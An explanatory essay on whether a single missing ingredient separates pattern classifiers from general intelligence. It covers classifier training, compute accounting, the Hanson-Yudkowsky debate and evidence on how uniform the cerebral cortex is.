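# The missing ingredient between pattern classifiers and general intelligence, and what it would cost to compute

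## Classifiers, the cerebral cortex and how computation is counted

Forecasters of artificial intelligence use the phrases "special sauce" and "secret sauce" for the missing ingredient that would turn a pattern classifier into a general intelligence. A classifier is a model that maps an input to one of a fixed set of labels, usually by giving each label a probability. General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level.

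The idea that something was missing came from the success of neural networks at naming the objects in photographs. The standard test was an annual contest, begun in 2010, that used about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the system's five highest-ranked labels. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track. The human error rate of about 5% comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which describes a test of trained annotators on 1,500 of the images. One annotator still beat GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, by about 1.7 percentage points. Early in 2015, *Delving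 Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, below the annotator's 5.1%.

That comparison is narrower than it sounds. Most of the human errors came from confusing very similar categories or not knowing that a category was on the list, and more practice would have removed some of these errors. The network still failed on pictures that people find easy, especially where the answer depended on context or general knowledge. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* explicitly denied that machine vision had overtaken human vision in general. Some of the official labels were also wrong or ambiguous. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the leading models exceed 95% accuracy with corrected labels.

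So the networks had caught up with people on this one test. But such a network outputs only a list of 1,000 probabilities, one for each category it was trained on. It cannot answer a question about the picture or plan a route through the scene, and it needs further training to recognise any other category.

### A classifier, step by step

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) divides a trained classifier into four parts: a numerical representation of the input, a function that turns it into probabilities, a measure of error, and a procedure that reduces the error. A toy example, in which a picture of four pixels is labelled cat, dog or ship, shows all four. Its layout comes from Stanford's *CS231n 10th Anniversary Lecture 2* (2025), but the numbers are invented.

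Let the brightness of the four pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, be 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and let the true label be "cat". Each label has four weights, one for each pixel, and a bias, which is a constant that raises or lowers the label's score whatever the picture. To get a score, the classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. For "cat" this gives

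(0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0) + (−0.2 × 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.8.

The same sum gives 1.2 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". Scores can be negative or larger than 1, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The three powers are 2.23, 3.32 and 1.00, the total is 6.55, and the probabilities are 0.34, 0.51 and 0.15. The classifier's best guess is "dog", which is wrong.

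| Label | Weights | Bias | Score | Probability | Probability after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true label) | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Dog | 0.9, 0.2, −0.5, 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Ship | −0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true label. Here "cat" received 0.34, so the error is −ln 0.34, or about 1.08. The error would be zero if that probability were 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

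Learning means changing the weights to reduce this error. The standard procedure, gradient descent, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. For a classifier this simple, the change in a weight is step size × (target − probability) × pixel brightness, where the target is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. With a step size of 0.5, the first "cat" weight rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.34) × 1 = 0.33, from 0.6 to 0.93. The first "dog" weight falls by about 0.25. The weights on the third pixel don't change, because that pixel was black and contributed nothing to any score. The biases change as if they were weights on a pixel of brightness 1. After these changes, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.66 on the same picture, and the error drops to 0.41.

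A correction that helps with one picture can worsen the results on another, so training takes small steps and goes through a large set of pictures many times. The networks that won the ImageNet contest also had many layers of weighted sums, each feeding the next through a simple non-linear function, and only the last layer produced the scores. Training corrects the earlier layers using backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to the error.

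### Language models are classifiers too

A large language model, the kind of network behind present-day chatbots, takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Formally, this is classification with the vocabulary as the set of labels, and Jurafsky and Martin present it that way. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) also notes that most language models learn by classifying tokens, although people do not traditionally think of them as classifiers.

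Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the step with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut to four words. The network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5, and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The error is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and gradient descent again corrects the weights. Unlike with photographs, nobody has to label the data, since the next word of the text is the label. Many words could also reasonably follow "thanks for", whereas a photograph of a cat usually has one right label.

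Unlike an image classifier, a language model is used in a loop. The system picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it may first produce "Charles" and then, with "Charles" added to its input, "Darwin". An image classifier's output can't serve as its next input because a label like "dog" is not a picture.

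The loop changes what a simple classifier can compute. The function XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A classifier that only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold cannot compute XOR in one step, but it can do so in two if it can write down an intermediate result. For inputs a and b, it first writes c = 1 if a + b exceeds 1.5, and c = 0 otherwise. It then outputs 1 if a + b − 2c exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Both steps compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and the answer is right for all four combinations of a and b.

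Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved a far more general version. For any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate the function, provided the texts spell out the intermediate steps. He also trained a fairly simple network of 775 million parameters, without the attention mechanism that most language models rely on, to multiply four-digit numbers step by step. It did about as well as a 7-billion-parameter model built for arithmetic. Malach treats the number of intermediate tokens a task requires as a separate measure of complexity, which can be traded off against the complexity of the predictor. He notes that it is often impractical to supply training texts with every step written out.

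Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, used automated trial and error to find a prompt that made Meta's language model Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct carry out 1,857 rules correctly. Each rule reads two symbols from a string and adds one or two to its end. Together, the rules can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm. Untrained networks with random weights could also carry out every rule once the researchers had learned a suitable code for translating the symbols into the network's inputs. However, the proof assumes a string that can grow without limit, well past the amount of text the model reads at once.

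This result is little evidence of intelligence, because any desktop computer with enough memory is universal in the same sense. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds no computational power but makes the system easier to program, so that a request in ordinary language has a chance of producing the wanted computation. Still, their result and Malach's show that we can't infer a system's limits from the name "classification model", which describes a single step and not what the system can do when its steps build on one another. Whether a classifier in a loop learns a wide range of tasks depends on its training, data and memory.

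### The cerebral cortex

The human brain is the only known example of human-level general intelligence, and arguments about the missing ingredient usually focus on its cerebral cortex. The cortex is the outer sheet of the brain's two hemispheres. It is a few millimetres thick and folded into ridges and grooves, which let a large surface fit inside the skull. Most of it has six layers, which differ in the types and density of their cells. Broadly, the middle layers receive signals from deeper structures, the upper layers connect cortical areas with one another, and the lower layers send signals back down. The long nerve fibres beneath the cortex form the white matter.

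Sensory areas of the cortex receive signals that originate in the eyes, ears, skin and other sense organs, and motor areas direct movement. Much of the remaining surface consists of association areas, which combine information from several sources and take part in language, memory and planning. An image classifier corresponds at best to part of the visual areas, so cortical uniformity, the claim that all these areas share one structure and one way of working, matters a great deal to the argument.

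Any comparison of the brain with a computer has to either include or deliberately leave out the structures below and behind the cortex. *All brains are made of this*, a comparison of 27 species, groups them into the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and "the rest of brain". The cerebellum helps to coordinate movement. The rest includes the brainstem, which regulates breathing and wakefulness; the diencephalon, whose largest part, the thalamus, passes most sensory signals on to the cortex; and the striatum, which has a role in choosing actions and learning from reward.

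*The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the most commonly cited figures, 86 billion neurons for the whole brain and 16 billion, or 19%, for the cortex. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, so the cortex matters to the argument because of its functions rather than its share of neurons. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) still use 16 billion as the human average in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*.

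Both numbers are uncertain by a factor of about two, which is more than their frequent repetition suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion to four brains of men aged 50 to 71. He calculated that a sample of four shows only that the average lies between about 73 and 99 billion. A second group, using the same technique on five elderly women, found an average of 67 billion, with a range of uncertainty from 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely could find no convincing explanation for the difference. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

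### Counting computation

Engineers measure the work of a neural network in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, is a speed, the number of these operations per second.

The toy classifier shows how the counting goes. Each score takes four multiplications and four additions, so three scores take 24 FLOP, if one ignores the small extra cost of softmax. Those 24 FLOP are the inference compute, the cost of using the trained system once. Training compute is the total cost of learning. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculate it with the formula

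training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of passes through the data × number of examples.

A forward pass is one run from input to output. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which gives the factor of 3. Training the toy classifier on 1,000 pictures, ten times each, would therefore take 24 × 3 × 10 × 1,000 = 720,000 FLOP.

Erdil and Besiroglu give AlexNet's training compute as 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on 1.28 million images. If training went through the images 90 times, solving the formula for one use of the network gives about 1.4 billion FLOP. Training would then have taken as much computation as about 350 million uses.

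A second method estimates computation from the hardware. It multiplies the training time in seconds by the number of processors, the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, and the fraction of that speed achieved, which Erdil and Besiroglu often assume to be 0.3. A processor with a peak speed of 10¹³ FLOP/s, running at 30% of that speed, would take a little under two days to perform AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

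The compute needed to reach a given level of skill falls as methods improve. For ImageNet classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halved the required compute about every nine months, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months. A FLOP count therefore always applies to a particular method, and a large one may reflect a poor method more than a hard task.

A language model generates text in a loop, with another forward pass for each token, so an answer with 1,000 tokens of intermediate working takes roughly 1,000 times as much compute as a single classification by the same network. An answer can therefore use a lot of compute even when each step uses little and training compute stays the same.

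## What a missing ingredient would be, and four ways it can be cheap or expensive

People argued about whether AI lacks one big thing or many small ones long before a neural network won the ImageNet contest. In September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson argued for many small ones on an internet mailing list. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, he reasoned, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else. This was plainly false, which suggested to him that progress depends on many small insights that take years to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, replied with a theory from evolutionary biology that adaptation takes a few large mutations and far more small ones.

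Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on a blog in 2008 and in a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a jump, within weeks or hours, from an ordinary AI to one far more intelligent than anything else. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he expected AI to advance through "discrete jumps, bottlenecks, bonanzas, insights". In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that the disagreement came down to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are.

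Some of Yudkowsky's evidence came from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans have far outdone their nearest relatives, and no chimpanzee can work as a scientist. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. Both facts suggest a general ability that a brain can have more or less of. Hanson replied that language and free hands had allowed humans to build up culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough of it and a great deal after that. Test scores could be correlated because of brain chemistry, or because people with different talents have children together. If these explanations are right, neither fact requires a special design. His own case rested on studies of innovation, which find that most value comes from small improvements, and on the history of AI, where many successes came from running old methods on cheaper hardware. In *Why Not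 Wait On AI Risk?*, he added that progress in a narrow technology is often lumpy, but the lumps average out over a field as broad as "mental tasks".

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* comes closer to Hanson, finding no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare. But a single large insight doesn't have to cause a jump. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page that gathers the arguments on both sides, notes that researchers could discover everything important about intelligence early and still lack the computing power to run it cheaply, in which case progress would depend on improvements in hardware.

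Yudkowsky believed that a few insights would matter most and that the resulting AI would run on little hardware. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the two men's predictions, reports his rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. It judges him "quite wrong" about compute, because the successes from AlexNet onwards relied on ever larger amounts of it. Those successes are good evidence about how researchers have made progress so far, but weaker evidence about the least compute a mind could need, since there may be an undiscovered method that needs much less.

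Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked how diverse the necessary advances would be. He distinguished intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that carry them out. Many people he spoke to assumed that each function needs its own algorithm, so that reading the scientific literature and choosing a good research question would be separate problems. Others thought that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms. Karnofsky found neuroscience and AI research compatible with either view. He saw a "live possibility" that deep learning (training networks with many layers), plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough to outperform humans in many intellectual fields. He also described deep learning as conceptually fairly simple but dependent on complex computations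 and decades of hardware improvements.

The name "secret sauce question" comes from Lagerros (2018), in *Brains and backprop*. Deep learning still did worse than people at many tasks, and he suggested that human-level AI requires either entirely new learning algorithms or much better versions of the current algorithms and their hardware. He proposed to settle the question by finding out whether the brain learns by backpropagation. A commenter on the essay recalled asking Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, how many non-trivial theoretical insights stood between current AI and superintelligence. As the commenter approximately remembered it, Christiano answered "plausibly zero or one" and said he thought there had been none since the 1980s. That answer is less dramatic than it sounds, because by the same count the field had needed no new insights in thirty years to go from struggling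 with photographs to naming the objects in them about as well as people do.

### What the ingredient could be

Lagerros was asking about a learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes a network's connections. The toy classifier that mistook a cat for a dog used gradient descent as its rule. A better rule might let the network learn more from each picture, and so need fewer pictures, or it might take more arithmetic for each correction.

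The ingredient could also be a different objective, which is what the learning rule trains a system to do. An image classifier is trained to predict the right label and a language model to predict the next token, while a game-playing system can be trained to maximize a reward, such as a point for each win. The same rule produces quite different skills in the three cases. Lagerros notes that most deep learning researchers look for better objectives and leave the learning algorithm alone.

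Another possibility is an added module, such as a memory that keeps what the system learned last week, or a search procedure that tries several moves before choosing one. One of Lagerros's commenters expected several missing ingredients, and cited long-term memory as an unsolved problem that might require freezing some connections or adding neurons. Another commenter thought the bottleneck was how a system represents knowledge. Capsule networks, for instance, are designed to represent three-dimensional objects from flat pictures. They learn by backpropagation, as ordinary image classifiers do, so any advantage they have must come from their design.

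The missing ingredient might also be scale alone, meaning more connections, data and computation with everything else unchanged. This can require little more than changing a few numbers in the program, and nearly all the cost is in the compute.

Or there may be no missing ingredient. On this view, existing methods are enough, and general intelligence requires only many small improvements and a great deal of knowledge. Hanson was close to this position. He cited Douglas Lenat, who had concluded from his AI program Eurisko that the main obstacle was how little such systems knew. Lenat's later project, Cyc, is a database of facts entered by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that Cyc now holds about 25 million logical statements, but considers it the wrong approach because machine learning surpasses it at almost everything. Unlike scale, this kind of knowledge takes a very long description,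 even if looking up a fact takes hardly any computation.

### The objection that no single ingredient exists

All these candidates except the last assume that general intelligence is one thing that a system can lack. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, but there is no neutral way to list and weight them. Two equally plausible scoring methods might therefore give the same system very different scores. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a standard that ignores such tasks favours what humans happen to do well. If generality varies by degree along many dimensions,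 no line separates pattern classifiers from general intelligence, and it makes little sense to look for a single missing ingredient.

This is a sound objection to a single scale of intelligence, but a weaker one to the idea of a single ingredient, because one cause can improve many separate abilities. Literacy, for example, helps a person cook from recipes, follow the news and study law. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that chess programs are much narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. So we can still ask what would make a narrow system much broader, as long as we specify which tasks count. Here, we count the tasks that people can learn.

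The 2022 post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* raises a different doubt, about how general intelligence works. It calls general intelligence compact if a single efficient method can handle the problems that come up in the real world. The alternative is an ensemble, in which a system selects, creates and combines many narrow methods. The post argues that the human brain is closer to an ensemble. Damage to one region can leave people unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and people seem to get good at chess or the piano by developing specialised circuits. The post also acknowledges that in people born blind, the brain's visual areas take on other work, such as reading Braille, which suggests a more general ability to learn.

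Its other argument relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose we are looking for one name in a randomly ordered list of a million. No order of looking is better than another, and the search takes about 500,000 looks on average. If the list is alphabetical, binary search finds any name in about 20 looks by checking the middle name, discarding the half that cannot contain the right one, and repeating. Its advantage comes from the list's order, and it works on any sorted list. The theorems therefore rule out a method that is best for every conceivable problem, but not one that does well across the problems of a world with a lot of regularity. It is still unknown how much regularity the real world has and whether one method can exploit most of it.

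A commenter objected that the post had left out an important distinction between systems with a fixed set of special-purpose methods and systems that can create new ones as they need them. The reply was that the post's ensemble model already referred mainly to the second kind. But then the general procedure that creates the specialised methods is a good candidate for the missing ingredient, because improving it would help with every later task, even if getting better at chess did not improve one's piano playing.

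### Four costs

Whether the ingredient is cheap depends on which of at least four measures is used. The first is description length, the size of the shortest program that specifies the ingredient, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity. *Secret sauce for intelligence* gives the roughly 750 megabytes of information in the human genome as an upper limit on how much a general intelligence needs to have built in, as opposed to learned. A limit on description length does not limit how long the program takes to run. The second and third measures are the compute needed for training and for inference. The fourth is the research needed to find the ingredient, including all the failed experiments.

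Christiano's answer under Lagerros's essay gives some idea of how much research finding a missing ingredient might take. He imagined good graduate students from 1990 with the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, a large budget, and none of the AI methods invented in between. He thought it plausible that 20 of them could come close to the best results of 2017, in learning from labelled examples and in learning from reward, within three years, or 60 person-years of work. If they could also ask one yes-or-no question a month about which approach to explore, he considered success more likely than not. They would get 36 answers, or 36 bits of information. His estimate suggests that a very short hint can save a lot of searching, though he wasn't describing the research needed for general intelligence, and nobody has run the experiment.

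Research also uses compute. Lagerros estimated that testing a new idea in deep learning takes anywhere from weeks to years of a graphics processor's time, while training a powerful design, once someone has found it, can take as little as a day. Evolution is an extreme case of a simple search with a huge bill. The compute that goes into a new kind of system is therefore

total compute = research compute + training compute + (number of uses × inference compute).

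Description length doesn't appear in this sum, and a short program can make any of the terms large.

The clearest example is AIXI, a one-equation definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI considers every program that would have produced its observations so far, given its past actions. Each program is a possible explanation of the world, and a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the programs by weight.

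No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine whether a given program will eventually produce the right output or run forever. Limiting the length of the programs makes the task finite but still impractical. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of exactly 100 bits, about the length of 13 typed characters. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would take about 40,000 years to choose a single action. For this reason, *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* does not describe AIXI as compact, however short its description may appear.

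A chess program can play perfectly by trying every legal move, every reply to it and so on to the end of each game, and then choosing the move with the best result it can guarantee. The rules of chess and this procedure fit in a few pages of code, and the program needs no training. But with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and 40 moves by each side give about (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰. The program can save work by remembering positions it has already examined, but there are still more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions. All of this computation happens at inference. A system that uses a trained network to judge positions can play very well, though not perfectly, after looking at a tiny fraction of the continuations. It takes more compute to train, and its description is much longer because it includes the network's weights, but it needs far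 less compute to choose a move.

So a simple ingredient can take a lot of compute, but it doesn't have to, as the fast Fourier transform shows. A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its component frequencies. For a signal of n points it produces n outputs, and each output depends on all n points, so the direct method takes about n² steps, or 10¹² for a million points.

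The fast version separates the points in even positions from those in odd positions, transforms each half separately, and combines the results in about n steps. Transforming a half directly takes a quarter as many steps as transforming the whole, so one split cuts the work almost in half, from n² to n²/2 + n. The method keeps splitting the halves in the same way until only single points remain. A million points take about 20 rounds of splitting, each with about a million steps of combining, for a total of about 2 × 10⁷ steps. This gives the same result as the direct method with one fifty-thousandth of the work. At a billion steps per second, the direct method takes almost 17 minutes and the fast one takes a fiftieth of a second.

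The fast program is a little longer than the direct one and still fits on a page, but it was hard to find. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out a version around 1805, but the method came into wide use only after James Cooley and John Tukey published theirs in 1965. Speedups this large usually come from a change of method. *Why AI may not foom* observes that programmers get the biggest gains from choosing the right general algorithm and quickly diminishing returns from adjusting the details. An ingredient of this kind would make an AI system more capable and cheaper, because the system could do far more useful work with the same amount of computation.

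An ingredient can also increase the compute needed for one stage and still reduce the total. As an invented example, suppose a system takes 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and 10¹² FLOP for each use, and a new memory module raises training to 10²⁰ FLOP but cuts each use to 10⁹. After a billion uses, excluding research, the total is about 10²⁰ FLOP with the module and 10²¹ without it. The total is lower with the module after roughly 100 million uses. A forecast that starts with a classifier's compute and adds an extra amount for whatever is missing therefore assumes that the ingredient increases the total.

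## How uniform the cerebral cortex is

The areas of the cerebral cortex do very different work but look much alike under a microscope. People who argue about the missing ingredient cite this observation more than any other, and the claims they base on it range from cautious to very bold.

### Mountcastle's claim

Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, studied the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch. In 1957 he reported that neurons stacked vertically work as a group. A National Academy of Sciences memoir of him (2024) describes these groups as columns, with each column processing its own kind of information.

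In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that such local circuits process their input in much the same way throughout the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes him as saying there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". If so, a neuroscientist who worked out the circuit in one area would learn a lot about how it works in the others. Mountcastle added that his idea was unrelated to Karl Lashley's "equipotentiality", roughly the view that one part of the cortex can stand in for another. Two areas can work alike but be unable to replace each other because each has its own connections to the rest of the brain.

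The engineer Jeff Hawkins popularised the argument in his book *On Intelligence* (2004), which the essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes. The same layers, cell types and connections appear in the areas for hearing, touch, movement and language, and the differences are often so slight that trained anatomists disagree about them. If the areas look the same, perhaps they perform the same operation, which Hawkins called a common algorithm. An area would then be visual only because it receives signals from the eyes, and the small differences in its appearance would also result from its connections. Information Philosopher points out that Mountcastle himself claimed only that the areas have a similar processing function, which leaves room for differences in detail.

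Otto Creutzfeldt had proposed a similar idea in 1977, comparing the cortex to a filter with the same properties in every area. In the passage that Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) quote in *The atoms of neural computation*, he presents this sameness as an assumption. They add that nearly four decades later, neuroscientists still had not agreed whether such a standard circuit exists.

Cortical areas look only roughly alike. *The Structural Model* (García Cabezas, 2019) reports that the number of layers and the sharpness of the boundaries between them increase along gradients across the neocortex, and that some areas have no distinct fourth layer. Similar appearance is also weak evidence of similar function. Two memory chips from the same production line look identical even if one holds a chess program and the other holds tax records. Because the chips store and retrieve their contents in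 the same way, we can infer something about their mechanism from their likeness, but nothing about their task. The question for the cortex is what its areas share.

### Three readings of "uniform"

In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Karnofsky, who was writing about the possibility that the brain uses only a few basic algorithms, asked whether neuroscience left that open. Marblestone, then at MIT, replied that it did, but that the answer depended on what one meant by an algorithm. He described three things the areas of the cortex might have in common.

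The boldest claim is that the cortex has a common computation, meaning that every area processes its input in the same way from moment to moment. Another is that it has a common learning rule, so experience changes the connections in the same way everywhere, but the areas can end up computing different things. A third is that it has a common communication interface. The areas would then exchange signals in a shared format, as computers of very different designs do when they exchange email, while their circuits, learning rules and computations could all be specialised.

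Marblestone gives backpropagation as an example of a common learning rule that can produce a huge number of different computations within a single artificial network. Image classifiers and language models both learn by backpropagation but end up with different weights and skills.

Both kinds of network still multiply and add, so in one sense their computation is the same too. But almost any nervous tissue would share a computation in that sense, so the claim is not very informative. Predictive coding is a more informative version of the claim. It is the theory that each area predicts the signals it is about to receive and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. *How uniform is the neocortex?* finds some physiological support for it in the visual and auditory areas, but only a theoretical account of how it might work in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

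Marblestone considered the common interface the most plausible of the three, followed by the common learning rule and then the common computation. He said that a small number of algorithms "might be 20 things, not 1 thing". He thought even 20 or 30 would be few enough for neuroscientists to try to understand them all and use them to inform AI.

Some of the 20 would lie outside the cortex, for example in the thalamus, the basal ganglia (deep structures that include the striatum) and the hippocampus, which is involved in memory and navigation. Hawkins regards the hippocampus as the top level of the cortical hierarchy, but neuroscientists do not agree on this. So even a perfectly uniform cortex would not mean that the whole brain runs on one algorithm.

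Marblestone suspected that the cortex was less uniform than it looked. He expected its areas to be like hands and feet, which grow from related genetic programs but differ in important ways. He thought the differences between areas were too fine for the brain maps of 2016 to reveal. One possibility he was exploring was that the areas share a powerful learning rule and their differences determine what each area learns to do.

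### Neurons under a patch of surface

Part of the uniformity claim can be expressed as neuron counts. In *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980) cut brains into slices 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick. They counted every neuron in strips 30 micrometres wide, running from the outer surface of the cortex down to the white matter. They chose this width partly because earlier research suggested that the simplest functional column is about that wide. The table gives their average counts, rounded to whole neurons.

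| Species | Motor | Touch | Frontal | Temporal | Parietal | Primary visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 109 | 112 | 111 | 111 | 105 | 112 |
| Rat | 108 | 107 | 104 | 108 | 105 | 108 |
| Cat | 104 | 107 | 108 | 114 | 111 | 110 |
| Macaque monkey | 110 | 109 | 112 | 110 | 115 | 268 |
| Human | 102 | 104 | 103 | 108 | 104 | 259 |

The human cortex is thicker than the mouse's, but its neurons are further apart, so the number of neurons beneath a given area of surface is almost the same. The one large exception is the primary visual cortex of primates, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, which has about 2.5 times as many neurons per strip. Each strip covers 750 square micrometres of surface, so 110 neurons per strip is about 147,000 per square millimetre. Human tissue shrank by 18% in length during preparation, and correcting for that gives about 99,000.

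An accident provided a check on the method. One monkey's visual cortex gave counts of about 170 instead of 270, and the researchers then discovered that its slices were only 15 micrometres thick. Slices that thin should contain about 162. Comparison with an earlier study of human brains was less reassuring. That study had found almost twice as many neurons in the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge on the side of the brain, as in the motor and touch areas. Rockel and colleagues took their human temporal samples from the same ridge and found no such difference, but they still considered the two studies to agree well after allowing for differences in method.

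Carlo and Stevens (*Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, 2013) repeated the experiment with modern stereology, statistical methods for estimating the number of objects in a volume from samples of it, and confirmed the original result. Srinivasan, Carlo and Stevens (*Predicting visual acuity from the structure of visual cortex*, 2015) confirmed the higher count in the visual cortex of primates.

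Other researchers get very different results by cutting out a whole area, breaking the tissue down and counting cells in a sample of the mixture. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives averages of 10,752 neurons per square millimetre of cortex in the elephant, 80,064 in humans and 122,998 in the squirrel monkey, an elevenfold range. The paper attributes the earlier finding of constancy to small samples from few species.

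Differences within a single brain matter more here. For one owl monkey, *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates* reports 50,000 neurons per square millimetre in the primary motor cortex, 158,554 in the primary visual cortex and an average of 106,227 for the whole cortex. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the primary visual cortex contains about a third of all cortical neurons in non-human primates. If that holds for this monkey, the primary visual cortex covers about 22% of the cortical surface, and the rest of the cortex averages about 91,000 neurons per square millimetre. The motor cortex has little more than half that density, so the primary visual cortex cannot explain all the variation.

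In the mouse, the surface area of a cortical region accounts for only about 54% of the variation in its number of neurons, according to *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*. If the number of neurons per unit of surface area were constant, surface area would account for nearly all of the variation. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* also reports that this number is not constant, and divides the human grey matter into two zones with different distributions of neurons.

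These results count against the strictest version of uniformity, in which the cortex repeats one module with a fixed set of cells. Narrow vertical groups of closely connected neurons, called minicolumns, occur in every cortical area, according to *Evolution of Columns, Modules, and Domains in the Neocortex of Primates* (2013). Hosoya (2018) compares similar repeating circuits to Lego bricks. But *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* finds that recent work does not support the idea of a standard minicolumn with the same cells and connections everywhere.

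The counts are much weaker evidence about whether the cortex has a common learning rule. The layers of an artificial network can differ tenfold in size and still all learn by backpropagation, and layers of equal size can do unrelated things. *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990) had already argued that the cortex does not need identical modules. Simple rules of interaction between neurons, with complex input, can produce complicated patterns that vary between areas, species and individuals.

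### Ferrets with visual signals in the auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for a common learning rule comes from experiments on ferrets by Mriganka Sur and his collaborators. Soon after the ferrets were born, the researchers surgically cut off signals from the ear to the auditory part of the thalamus. Nerve fibres from the eye grew into it instead, and its existing connections carried the visual signals to the primary auditory cortex. The researchers did not connect the eye to the cortex themselves, although retellings often imply that they did.

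Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur described the resulting cortex in 2000. In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle, and neurons that prefer similar angles sit together in an orderly map. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed such neurons, and they were about as selective as those in a normal visual cortex, but their map was less orderly. Sideways connections within the area became patchier than in a normal auditory cortex but stayed less patchy than in a visual one.

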